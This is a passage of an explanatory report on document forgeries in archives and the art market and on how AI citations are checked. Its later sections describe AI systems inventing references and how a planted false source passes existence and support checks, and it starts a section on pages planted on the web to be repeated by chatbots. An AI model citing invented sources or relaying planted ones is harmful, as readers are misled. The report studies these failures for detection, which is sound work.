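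Prosecutors concluded that there was enough evidence to charge a suspect with forgery and criminal damage, according to the Associated Press story *WWII forgeries seek to defame Churchill* in the Daily Herald. But they did not name the suspect, and they decided that prosecuting was not in the public interest because the suspect was in poor health. Nobody was prosecuted, so no court has ruled on who made the documents or who put them in the files. Eight historians, including Antony Beevor and Andrew Roberts, signed an open letter urging the police to act.

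### Why custody counts as evidence

Readers had reason to trust a letter because it was at Kew. Hilary Jenkinson, an English archival theorist, linked a record's authenticity to its continuous custody by the body that created it and that body's legitimate successors. In the Society of American Archivists' summary of his argument, the creator has an interest in keeping its records free from tampering. A ministry, for example, relies on its own letters when it makes later decisions. If the letters then pass directly to an archivist, no outsider has had a chance to interfere with them.

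American courts use a similar idea. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(8), the "ancient documents" rule, a party can authenticate a document by showing that:

- its condition creates no suspicion about its authenticity;
- it was in a place where, if authentic, it would likely be;
- it is at least 20 years old when offered.

Meeting these conditions gets the document past the authentication requirement, and the other side can still argue that it is a forgery.

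Documents kept in archives meet the condition about place particularly easily. In *United States v. Firishchak* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted documents from the Second World War partly because an expert testified that they were in a state regional archive, where one would expect to find them. vLex's *§ 28.08 Ancient Documents* cites the case as an example of the rule. The National Law Review's *Time Marches, Memories Fade and Witnesses Die* says courts often accept a reasonable explanation of why a document was where it was.

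The age condition also offers less protection against a recent forgery with an old date on it. The older common-law rule required 30 years, partly because witnesses to a document's signing would probably have died by then. The committee that drafted the federal rule reduced this to 20 years and put more weight on "the unlikeliness of a still viable fraud", according to its note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 902*. This makes sense for a forgery made at about the time it is dated. Someone who forged a deed in 1950 to win a lawsuit in 1951 has little to gain from it in 1990. But Drewe made his supposedly old catalogue in about 1993, when he had new paintings to sell. The National Law Review article notes that courts generally take a document's age from the date written on it, so they can end up accepting a forgery's false date as evidence of its age.

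Drewe's catalogue could probably have met all three conditions, since it looked old, had an old date, and was in the right volume in the right library. The Kew forgeries are a harder case. They were in the national repository for government papers, where such letters would be kept, but in files where they had no reason to be. They met the condition about place only if "place" means the building rather than the file. Someone who asked whether the letters belonged in those files would have had good reason to be suspicious without any laboratory test.

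Finding a document in an archive does not prove that it has been there all along. According to InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, the older form of the rule presumed the authenticity of records "maintained" in proper custody over a substantial period. Jenkinson's argument also depends on such custody. It covers letters that a ministry transferred to the archive, but not a sheet that a reader brought in decades later in a folder. If the archive has no list of every page in a file, the two look the same to a historian who opens it.

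The drafters of the federal rule for authenticating old documents extended it to data stored electronically. They reasoned that since appearance matters less for such data, custody and the place of discovery matter more. For many years, an exception to the ban on hearsay also let courts use the statements in a document that met the rule as evidence that they were true. Rule-makers have since limited that exception to documents from before 1998 because of concern about old and unreliable electronic information, according to notes published by US Courts. They did not change the authentication rule, so age and place of discovery can still authenticate a file from 2000.

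### Guarding against theft

Houghton writes that librarians and archivists pay a lot of attention to security, but usually to stop people taking things out, and that they were not generally looking for someone who might put things in. Kew also had extensive security measures, but until the forgeries came to light, they were all aimed at preventing people from smuggling documents out, according to a Daily Telegraph report excerpted in History News Network's *British police start inquiry into archives forgery*.

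It was reasonable for archives to prioritise preventing theft, because thieves can sell old documents and archives have long experience of losing them. The next reader may also notice a missing document and report it, whereas a planted page leaves no gap and looks as though it belongs in the file. Staff can search bags at the exit for archive property, but they have no easy way to recognise a forged letter among the papers a researcher brings in.

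The National Archives found no record of forgeries before 2005 in its own history or its predecessor's. A spokesperson called the case a one-off, nationally and internationally. Yet Drewe had gone to prison six years earlier for a fraud that involved planting documents elsewhere in London. Houghton had described Drewe's methods at an international library conference in 2003, while someone was planting papers at Kew. An archive that doesn't look for planted documents will have few on record, so having no record of them is weak evidence that there were none.

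The National Archives has since added cameras and regular patrols of its reading rooms, and the Tate and the V&A also tightened their procedures. Houghton was unsure how much further libraries could go. Any access carries some risk, as it does on Wikipedia, where people who can correct an article can also insert a falsehood. Stricter vetting of readers would help only if someone checked their references, and Drewe had written his own. Inspecting rare items when a library acquires them might catch material altered earlier, but she questioned whether this was practical or worth the effort.

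In 2007 the National Archives moved the forgeries out of the files and into a separate series, RW 4, which is open to readers. Fenton thinks the archives probably hold more forgeries from the same source, though not many.

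## How the forgeries were exposed

Drewe and the forger at Kew put false papers where a careful checker would look, so finding a document in the right archive no longer showed that it was genuine. The checks that exposed these forgeries, and the simpler ones that sellers supplied with the artwork, compared them with something else, such as another copy of the same catalogue or the year in which a pigment came into use. There were six main types:

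| Check | What the checker compares | Main example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | A document with a copy the forger did not reach | Drewe's catalogue | Proof of tampering, with other evidence |
| The original | A photocopy with the document it supposedly reproduces | Drewe's bills of sale | Suspicion |
| Separate knowledge | A work with what the artist's family or specialists know | Drewe's de Staël | Strong suspicion |
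| Anachronism | The stated date with the age of materials and details | The Kew letterheads | Proof of falsity |
| Common origin | Supposedly unrelated documents with each other | The Kew typewriters | Proof of a link, but not of who is responsible |
| Changing story | A seller's account with earlier versions of it | Knoedler | Suspicion |

### A copy the forger had missed

When Drewe replaced the O'Hana Gallery catalogue in the National Art Library, he didn't know that the library owned a second copy. That copy listed only one Giacometti, not the three in his replacement. The V&A describes the discovery as instrumental in his downfall, because it finally provided solid evidence that Myatt's paintings were forgeries.

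A mismatch between two copies doesn't show which one is false. Both could be genuine, since the gallery might have reprinted its catalogue with late additions. The police search of Drewe's house in April 1996 ruled out that explanation. Peter Landesman's magazine article on the case, partly reproduced in A Família da História da Arte's *A 20th-Century Master Scam* (2007), describes two of the library's missing catalogues on the kitchen table, still in the museum bag Drewe had used to smuggle them out. Police also found a pristine copy of the forged catalogue, without the rust and stains he had added to the one on the library's shelves.

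This check works well for printed material, because a gallery prints many copies of a catalogue and a forger would have to find them all. It couldn't have helped with the Hanover Gallery album at the Tate, because there is only one copy.

### Asking for the original

Dealers who had bought or been offered Drewe's paintings had photocopies of documents that were supposedly in the Tate Archive. According to Houghton, someone asked the archivist, Jennifer Booth, to confirm that the originals were there, and she couldn't find them. She first suspected misfiling or theft, the most likely explanations, and only later began to suspect that the originals had never existed.

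Her hesitation was reasonable. Suppose an archive fails to find one in fifty of the genuine documents it looks for. One missing original then means little. The chance that three genuine documents would all be missing is one in 125,000 if the losses are unrelated. But losses are often related, since a thief who wanted papers from one gallery might take several from the same box. Several missing originals are therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the cause could be either forgery or theft.

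The J. Paul Getty Museum had a similar experience with a kouros, a type of ancient Greek statue showing a standing youth. The marble figure arrived from Switzerland in seven pieces in September 1983. According to its papers, Jean Lauffenburger, a collector in Geneva, had owned it since the 1930s, and photocopied letters suggested that several people had seen it there, including the eminent scholar Ernst Langlotz. Marion True, the museum's curator of antiquities, writes in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993) that when the museum asked for the original letters, it was told they had disappeared. A family can easily lose old letters, so this answer proved nothing either, but it gave the museum a reason to have the photocopies examined.

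A missing record means more when an artist's other records are complete. The first paintings that Glafira Rosales brought to Knoedler were supposedly by Richard Diebenkorn. Gardephe writes that Diebenkorn's family found it highly suspicious that one of the paintings had no documentation, because he and the family had kept meticulous records of his work.

### People with separate knowledge

The artists' families and the specialists who protected their reputations had knowledge that didn't come from Drewe's papers. Adrian Mibus, a London dealer, paid £32,500 for an abstract supposedly by Nicolas de Staël. He became suspicious and took it to Paris, where de Staël's widow, Françoise, told him it was a fake, according to The Art Newspaper.

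The Giacometti Association was the most persistent. It saw *Standing nude*, the painting illustrated in the forged catalogue, in June 1995 and expressed concern. That October, the owner consigned the picture to Sotheby's, which withdrew it at the Association's request shortly before publishing the auction catalogue. The Association examined the painting again in Paris and declared it a fake. According to FAD Magazine's *The Conman*, a review of a book about the case, the Association's Mary Lisa Palmer spotted a Myatt in a Sotheby's catalogue and demanded its withdrawal. This may have been a different picture, or the review may describe the same episode loosely. Houghton writes that the Association also did much to establish that a new wave of doubtful Giacomettis was reaching the market with doubtful documents.

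Specialists could also reject a picture despite its papers. The gallery Gimpel Fils paid £18,000 for an abstract attributed to Ben Nicholson, which came with doctored catalogues from two exhibitions in the early 1960s. In February 1996 the art historian Alan Bowness said it was a fake, and René Gimpel told the police. Bowness had already rejected another supposed Nicholson that came with a doctored catalogue.

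The unnamed Nicholson expert who backed down when shown the paperwork had also judged the picture correctly. The expert's mistake was to treat the papers as stronger evidence than the painting, even though the same person had supplied both. An opinion is more useful if the expert gives it before seeing the documents, because it is then independent of them.

Experts also got pictures wrong. After Drewe's trial, Christie's said that an independent expert had authenticated one of the fake Sutherlands, and Sotheby's said that it had relied on acknowledged outside experts where possible. Competent specialists also disagreed widely about the kouros. More than thirty experts inspected it after it arrived, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* (2012). It has details that resemble those of statues made up to nearly a century apart, which some scholars took as a sign that a modern sculptor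 had copied from several models.

Brunilde Sismondo-Ridgway, who defended the statue at a 1992 conference in Athens, objected that its critics could count any detail against it. If a detail matched a known statue, they said the forger had copied it, and if it matched nothing, they said the forger didn't know any better. Her objection is a good one, because stylistic evidence can help only if some findings would count in favour of authenticity. A critic should be able to say in advance what those findings would be.

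### Anachronisms

An anachronism avoids much of this disagreement, because a document cannot contain something that didn't exist on its stated date. The kouros letters had two. The one from Langlotz was dated 1952, but the postal code on its letterhead didn't exist until 1972. Another, dated 1955, carried the number of a bank account that wasn't opened until 1963, according to the archaeology blog Looting Matters (2008). A German specialist in typewriters and postal codes concluded that the photocopies were composites. The forger had probably taken the letterheads from later, genuine stationery without considering when the printed details came into use.

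This proved that the letters were fake, but not that the statue was. An owner with a genuine statue might forge papers to hide where it came from, for example if someone had recently dug it up illegally. The museum had also hoped to date the marble's weathered surface. Its scientific advisers thought the layer came from a natural change in the stone that no forger could induce. Later analysis showed that the layer was calcium oxalate, which forms when this type of marble reacts with oxalic acid. Lichens produce that acid, but forgers also use it to clean stone. In 1993, after years of research, the museum still couldn't say whether the statue was ancient.

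At Kew, the laboratory evidence was clearer. The document examiner Audrey Giles found that a recently made laser printer had produced letterheads on correspondence dated 1945, the Taipei Times reported. Laser printers didn't exist until the early 1970s, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out. Some of the letters were supposedly from Brendan Bracken, Churchill's minister of information. Giles also found pencil tracings under the ink signatures, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for officials to pencil in their own signatures before signing.

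The journalist Ben Fenton had been suspicious before any of these tests. Katz writes in *Recently uncovered documents in the British archives reveal dark secrets* that a colleague had already questioned the documents in an email, and that Fenton felt in his gut they were fakes as soon as he saw them. He also had what he called a "patriotic, almost jingoistic" hope that British officials hadn't done what the papers described, so his reaction alone would have been poor evidence. But he could point to features that others could check. A 2008 Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News lists pencil marks under some signatures, incorrect titles, and phrases such as "devastating repercussions", which was not in wide use in the 1940s.

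Unusual wording is weaker evidence of forgery than a laser-printed letterhead, because a phrase can be rare for decades before it becomes common, and an official in 1945 might have used it early. The incorrect titles are harder to explain, because the supposed authors would have known their own ranks. One of the Knoedler forgeries even misspelled the artist's name. Ann Freedman, the gallery's president, bought a supposed Jackson Pollock for herself in 2000 that was signed "Pollok", according to *De Sole v. Knoedler Gallery*, a lawyer's commentary from Art at Law.

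Paint can also be anachronistic. Wolfgang Beltracchi knew that titanium white would expose his forgery *Red Picture with Horses*, which was supposed to date from 1914. According to the scientist Nicholas Eastaugh, Beltracchi analysed his pigments for it but missed some. Michalska (2012) reports in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi* that it turned up in a painted sketch on the back of the picture. The discovery led to his arrest and conviction. A forger with better equipment might have passed the same test.

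Knoedler's paintings failed in the same way. In 2008 the gallery hired James Martin's laboratory, Orion Analytical, to test two supposed Robert Motherwells dated 1953 and 1955. According to the laboratory's draft report, the pigments didn't exist until ten years later. The laboratory also found circular scratches, visible only under magnification, that suggested someone had used an electric sander.

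Landesman writes that most of Myatt's pictures were painted in a household emulsion developed in the mid-1960s, which a laboratory could easily detect. The police learned about the paint from Myatt, after experts and auction houses had spent years discussing the style and history of the paintings.

### Signs of a common origin

Comparing suspect documents with each other can help expose forgeries. The 29 forgeries at Kew came from only four typewriters, according to Fenton's account in History News Network. They were spread over 12 files and were supposedly written by people in different places, including the Duke of Windsor, a minister and a Foreign Office official. The shared typewriters were therefore strong evidence that the papers had one source and did very little to corroborate each other.

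The National Archives' catalogue entry is inconsistent about how many documents the laboratories tested. It describes all 29 forgeries as tested, but if that total includes the six untested documents, the laboratories tested only 23.

The archives rejected those six because they resembled the proven forgeries. Inferring a common origin from this resemblance is reasonable, but less certain than a laboratory result. Genuine letters from the same years would also share some features with the forgeries, so the strength of the inference depends on how unusual the shared features were.

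Lewis reports that only Martin Allen was believed to have ordered all the affected files, which also seemed to suggest a common source. This is weaker evidence against Allen than it seems because of how investigators found the forgeries. After the first five, they found the other 24 among documents cited in Allen's books. A search limited to documents that one author has cited will find forgeries only in files that the author has probably read. The archives' reader records would be stronger evidence if investigators had checked a random sample of files that Allen never ordered and found no forgeries there. It is still relevant that no other reader was believed to have ordered all the affected files, but this may partly reflect how obscure and unrelated the files were. The records gave police a reason to question Allen, who denied any involvement, but they couldn't show who planted the papers.

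Police found rubber stamps with the seals of the Tate and of a religious order in Drewe's house, along with certificates of authenticity from two artists' estates and the scissors, glue and correction fluid for making more. Papers with the stamps of two separate institutions could therefore have come from the same house.

Mibus found a link without a police search because he knew who had supplied his pictures. After Madame de Staël rejected the abstract, he began to doubt a Bissière he had bought for £8,000, and he later recovered that money from Drewe. But when he sought a refund for the de Staël, Drewe's side offered him other works, including a set of Sutherlands. Mibus accepted them and put them up for sale at Christie's, but they were also fakes, and Christie's withdrew them shortly before a 1995 auction. One fake should reduce confidence in everything else from the same supplier, including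 works offered as compensation.

Looking for a common origin can also be inconclusive. In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier told the Getty about a small marble torso, undoubtedly a modern fake, that resembled the museum's kouros. It was rumoured in the art market that the same sculptor had carved both from one block. The museum bought the torso and compared it with the kouros, this time expecting to prove that the kouros was a fake. Both were made of marble from the island of Thasos, but they couldn't have come from the same block. The torso had marks from power tools, while the kouros had no tool marks inconsistent with ancient carving. This disproved the rumour about the block and made a shared sculptor unlikely, but it didn't show that the kouros was ancient, since a different and better forger might have carved it.

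### A story that changed under questioning

Investigators could check very little of the Mr X story except for one detail that Knoedler had added. By January 2000 the gallery was linking the paintings to Alfonso Ossorio, an artist who knew many of the Abstract Expressionists and had supposedly helped Mr X buy from them. In 2001 Knoedler sold a supposed Pollock to the collector Jack Levy, on condition that the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) reviewed it favourably.

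IFAR spent months consulting many Pollock specialists, searching archives, and comparing the painting's materials with those of a known Pollock from the same year. In its October 2003 report, IFAR rejected the claim about Ossorio, described differences in the materials as "disturbing", and said it had found no document linking the painting to either artist. Levy returned the painting and got his money back.

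Freedman testified that she then pressed Rosales for more information. The following month, Rosales called to say that the adviser had been David Herbert, a dealer who had since died. He had been the long-time companion of the Knoedler employee who introduced Rosales to the gallery. Knoedler searched archives relating to Herbert and found no connection to any of the paintings. It never gave IFAR the new name.

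The gallery's own records showed that the story had changed. At the 2016 trial, jurors saw two printouts from Knoedler's database about the Rothko that the De Soles had bought. The earlier one mentioned Ossorio, and the later one listed Herbert as the adviser instead, according to Gilbert (2016), in *Top US collector takes the stand in Knoedler trial*. Melissa de Medeiros, the gallery's researcher, testified that her work had made both stories "plausible", but that she had found no document identifying any work that Rosales brought in. Since the two stories were incompatible, their plausibility did not show that either was true.

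The timing of the change was suspicious, because Rosales named a new adviser only after outsiders had tested the old name and rejected it. The change alone doesn't prove fraud, since Mr X's son, if he had existed, might honestly have misremembered who advised his father fifty years earlier. Ossorio's name may also have come from the gallery. Freedman first testified that Rosales had introduced it, but later said that she and her colleagues had "surmised" his involvement. If they had, then when Rosales told them in January 2000 that the family had known Ossorio well, she was agreeing with a theory they already held.

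Something similar happened in November 2008, after the laboratory's draft report on the Motherwells. At a meeting with Rosales, the Knoedler employee Jaime Andrade remarked that Herbert and Ossorio had been close friends. He and Rosales then suggested that Mr X might have met one through the other. The next day, Rosales signed a statement that Ossorio had advised the collector in the early years and that Herbert had gradually taken over after 1951. The statement reconciled the two versions, but it contained no new document and nothing from a witness anyone could question.

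In May 2005 Knoedler asked Rosales to sign a form stating, among other things, that the owner had guaranteed the authenticity of the works. She refused, saying she was "not comfortable" with that clause, and the gallery removed it. Her refusal was a warning sign but not proof of fraud, since an honest agent might also decline to vouch for an owner's guarantee. The warning would have been more useful if Knoedler had stopped selling the paintings until it knew who the owner was.

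### Warnings that came too early to be convincing

By then, Knoedler had been receiving warnings for more than ten years. In 1994 John Elderfield, a curator at the Museum of Modern Art, told Freedman that the Diebenkorns were "dubious", and Diebenkorn's daughter told her that they didn't look right and had no provenance. In December 2007 and January 2008, the Dedalus Foundation, responsible for the Motherwell catalogue raisonné, told her that seven supposed Motherwells from Rosales were forgeries. Knoedler sold another Rosales "Rothko" in April 2008 for $7.2 million.

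Freedman received these warnings while earning a share of the gallery's profits that rose from 10% in early 1998 to 30% in April 2008. This gave her a financial reason to accept reassuring explanations, whether or not she believed the paintings were genuine. The De Soles settled their lawsuit in 2016, so the jury never decided what she had known.

Booth, at the Tate, had no such conflict of interest, but she lacked proof. She had become uneasy about Drewe and the missing originals, and she reported her concerns. Houghton writes that, to Booth's great frustration, nobody acted on the reports because nothing concrete connected the forgeries to Drewe's odd behaviour. Someone could have compared the Tate's catalogues with copies in other libraries without accusing anyone, which might have produced the evidence her superiors wanted.

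The National Archives also missed an early chance to expose the forgeries. In October 2004 an eminent historian of the Second World War wrote to question the authenticity of documents that Allen had cited. The archives made what its catalogue calls a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. Allen published *Himmler's Secret War* in May 2005. The catalogue mentions no laboratory tests until that summer, when the Daily Telegraph asked to have five documents examined at its own expense.

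## How AI citations are checked

The people who exposed the forgeries at Kew and the National Art Library examined the documents themselves. Automated checks of AI citations mostly compare an AI system's answer with the pages it cites. Unintentional mismatches between the two are common, and a computer can look for them in thousands of answers without knowing who wrote any of the pages.

### From an answer to a score

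Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, check a research agent's report in four steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it.
2. The program opens each cited address and extracts the text of the page.
3. A language model, acting as a judge, reads the text and decides whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the facts, numbers and dates in it.
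4. Each pair scores 1 or 0 for a working link, for relevance and for support. The system's score on each test is its share of 1s.

The third test, "Fact Check", checks whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A pair scores 0 if the page contradicts the sentence or doesn't mention the facts in it, or if the judge is uncertain.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that fails on support. An answer describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum of terms, and cites an online calculus textbook. The citation passes the first two tests because the link works and the textbook covers Taylor series. It fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

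The judge can also be wrong. Leung and colleagues wrote a report full of deliberate errors and misleading citations, then compared the verdicts of eight AI judges with labels that a person had reviewed. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of good citations that it passed, and has a maximum of 1. When judging whether citations supported their sentences, the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75. The differences were within the margin of error, so an expensive judge was not clearly better than a cheap one. This material was unusually hard, since only 18.4% of the citations supported their sentences. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AI judges agreed with human readers 93% of the time on ordinary chatbot answers.

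### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two measures to summarise the results for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Leaving statements uncited lowers recall, while adding irrelevant citations lowers precision, so a system that attaches many citations to every sentence can have high recall but low precision.

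Some citations support only part of a statement. Let F be the number of citations that fully support their statement, P the number of partial ones that count, and N the total number of citations:

precision = (F + P) / N

A partial citation counts only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone.

Suppose an AI system answers a question about a painting with four statements and cites five pages, A to E:

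| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The artist finished it in 1912 and sold it in 1925 | A, B | A has only the first date, B only the second | Yes, together | A, B |
| A museum bought it in 1950 | C | C gives the year as 1960 | No | None |
| It now hangs in Zurich | None | – | No | – |
| The artist died in 1931 | D, E | D has the date, E is about someone else | Yes | D |

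Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The statement that the painting hangs in Zurich may well be true, but it lowers recall because the reader has no page to check. Neither score changes if page D has the wrong year of death.

When Liu and colleagues had people judge four search engines in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Those systems are long out of date. The definitions have lasted better than the results, though not everyone uses the terms in the same way. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation passes the precision test if the page supports some key points of the statement. Page C might pass, since it says that a museum bought the painting. Two systems with the same "precision" may therefore have met different standards.

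### How often real pages support the claims

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. The pages supported the claims citing them much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked on a link would usually have found a page on the right subject, and might not have checked whether it supported the claim.

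Some of these failures may be checking errors. Because the checker applies a closing citation to earlier sentences, it will sometimes test a sentence against a page that was cited only for a later one. That would make the citations look less well supported than they were, though probably not by enough to explain most of the gap.

Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times an agent could use its search tools, and found that cited pages supported a smaller share of its claims when it could search more. With two uses, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims, but with 150 uses they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so checking only those would have missed the decline. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine a lot of material.

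Amani and colleagues collected conversations that 613 people had donated from their use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts themselves. They divided the answers into single claims and looked for support first in the citation directly after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. The citation directly after the claim supported only 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only in the uncited pages. At least 15–20% had no support in any of these places.

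These figures are consistent with the higher ones from Onweller and colleagues, who counted only sentences with a citation attached. They also show that many claims that look unsupported had a source, or what the art market would call a provenance, that the system didn't show the reader.

It is still worth checking whether a citation supports its claim, because supported claims tend to be more accurate. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the nearest citation supported them and 2.84 when Amani and colleagues could find no source.

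### Looking up a reference

A checker must establish that a source exists before reading it to see whether it supports the claim. There are two main ways to do this for academic work. Many papers have a permanent identifier, such as a DOI or a PubMed number, which the checker can look up and which should lead to one particular record. The checker can also search bibliographic databases for the title and measure how closely the best result matches.

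Checking a reference's title and checking its identifier each catch errors that the other can miss. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They compared titles without regard to capitals or punctuation, required a similarity of at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a person review every candidate. They then tested whether the identifier led to the same paper. One model had given the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Checking only that the title existed, or only that the number worked, would not have caught this error.

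Web pages have no central catalogue to check citations against. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Callison-Burch (2026) tried each cited address and looked for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. Some had gone offline, but 3–13% of all the addresses had no archived copy and had probably never existed, although the archive doesn't save every page. Amani and colleagues put invented addresses at only 1–2% of citations. When Callison-Burch gave models a tool to check their own links, dead links fell below 1%, so this part of the problem looks fairly easy to fix.

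### How many references are invented

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

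Some real references always fail such a search. The share that failed was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented, which gave an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method does not identify the individual fakes. The data end in August 2025, and the researchers projected the last four months. Nearly two-thirds of the August excess came from PubMed Central, where they had examined a sample of one paper in ten.

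Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models, published another audit of PubMed Central in The Lancet, which found far fewer invented references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the audit identified 4,046 in 2,810 papers, out of about 2.5 million. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone.

The two methods err in opposite directions. The Lancet team had to identify each fake individually. Topaz said in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the biggest technical problem, so the team had good reason to be strict and probably missed many fakes. Zhao and colleagues didn't have to judge individual references, but their total would include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as databases having less time to index new works cited in 2025 than those cited in 2021. Their sensitivity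 tests gave consistent results, but the large gap between the audits leaves the total quite uncertain.

The increase is better established, since both teams found it. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues also found that many papers had a few fakes each. Topaz began the audit after a journal editor questioned a reference in a commentary Topaz had written. A chatbot had inserted it while polishing the text, and he had missed it when he checked the citations.

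Tests of the models themselves find much higher rates of fake references, because no author has had a chance to remove them. In the September 2026 study, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no indexed paper. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 had a low rate partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references. For the five models released in 2026, the overall rate was 35.3%.

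A March 2026 audit shows how much these rates depend on the matching rule. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. It scored each reference out of 100, giving 60% of the weight to the title and 20% each to the authors and the year. If references scoring below 80 count as invented, the models invented 11.4% to 56.8% of their references. With a threshold of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%.

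The stricter figures probably exaggerate the problem, although Naser calls them conservative. About 58% of the references that failed the strict test scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a language model with web search look up 75 references in that band, and the model classified 71 as real. Most references in that band are therefore probably real papers with garbled details. Among 75 references in the group that Naser classed as invented, 8 also turned out to be real.

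### Where lookups fail

A real reference can look invented if the databases don't cover it. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) notes that a poorly indexed work can receive the same score as a fake. According to *CiteAudit* (2026), existing checkers also often make mistakes when a reference isn't in a clean, standard form. AI systems produce many such references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the details of 931 real papers, and only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Having the models revise their entries against official records raised this to 78.3%.

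False alarms matter because invented references are still rare in published work. Suppose three in every thousand references are invented, and a checker flags 94% of those but also 1% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 references, it would flag 282 fakes and 997 real works, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. Someone would then have to check the warnings by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manually confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as invented, though the researchers were deliberately cautious.

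An invented reference can also look real. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 known fakes that had passed peer review at a major AI conference. Each of the six it missed happened to resemble a real paper in both title and authors. The test included no genuine references, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Fake citations become harder to detect as they are copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that don't appear to exist but have entries because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted a fake that enough authors had copied. A catalogue raisonné that repeats a forged exhibition catalogue similarly makes the forgery look genuine.

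A checker who only searches the web for a cited title can accept a nonexistent reference, because someone may have uploaded a document under that title. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked the proceedings of four computing conferences. They found no references with nonexistent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, some of them reworded versions of real titles. One of the 38 did appear on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. The document had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and it went online on the day of the conference's submission deadline. It isn't clear why it was uploaded. Bienz and colleagues still counted the reference as nonexistent because nothing like it was in the publication cited.

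### A perfect score for a planted source

Suppose a research agent reads a scan of Drewe's forged catalogue and writes that the O'Hana Gallery exhibited three works by Giacometti. The catalogue exists, is relevant, and lists three Giacomettis. The answer has one statement and one citation, so recall and precision are both 100%. If the agent had learned elsewhere that the exhibition included only one Giacometti, and had written that with the same citation, both scores would have been zero, even though the statement was correct.

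In the support check used by *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, an AI judge must use only the supplied sources and assess "factual entailment, not writing quality or source authority" (the paper prints the full prompt). This instruction is sensible, because a judge that relied on its own knowledge might pass a true claim that the source doesn't contain. But it leaves the question of whether the source can be trusted to some other check.

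Some newer tests are stricter. The grading scheme in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) first checks that each main claim has a relevant citation, then separately checks whether the answer uses at least two independent sources and how it handles conflicts between them. These checks would help against a single planted page, but less against several planted by the same person, unless the judge could tell that the pages had a common origin, which may not be clear from the text alone.

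The table compares a planted source with two more familiar kinds of bad citation:

| Question | Invented reference | Misquoted paper | Planted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it what it purports to be? | – | Yes | No if forged, but yes if the author lies under their own name |
| Does it contain what the citation attributes to it? | – | No | Yes |
| Is it independent of the other sources? | – | Possibly | Not if the same person planted them |
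| Result of existence and support checks | Fails the existence check | Fails the support check | Passes both |

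## False sources planted on the web for AI to find

Since 2024 several people have published false pages to test whether AI chatbots would repeat them, and the chatbots often did. In larger audits of how chatbots handle state propaganda, the chatbots usually rejected it. Much of the difference is due to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that one false page can dominate the search results.

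### Bixonimania

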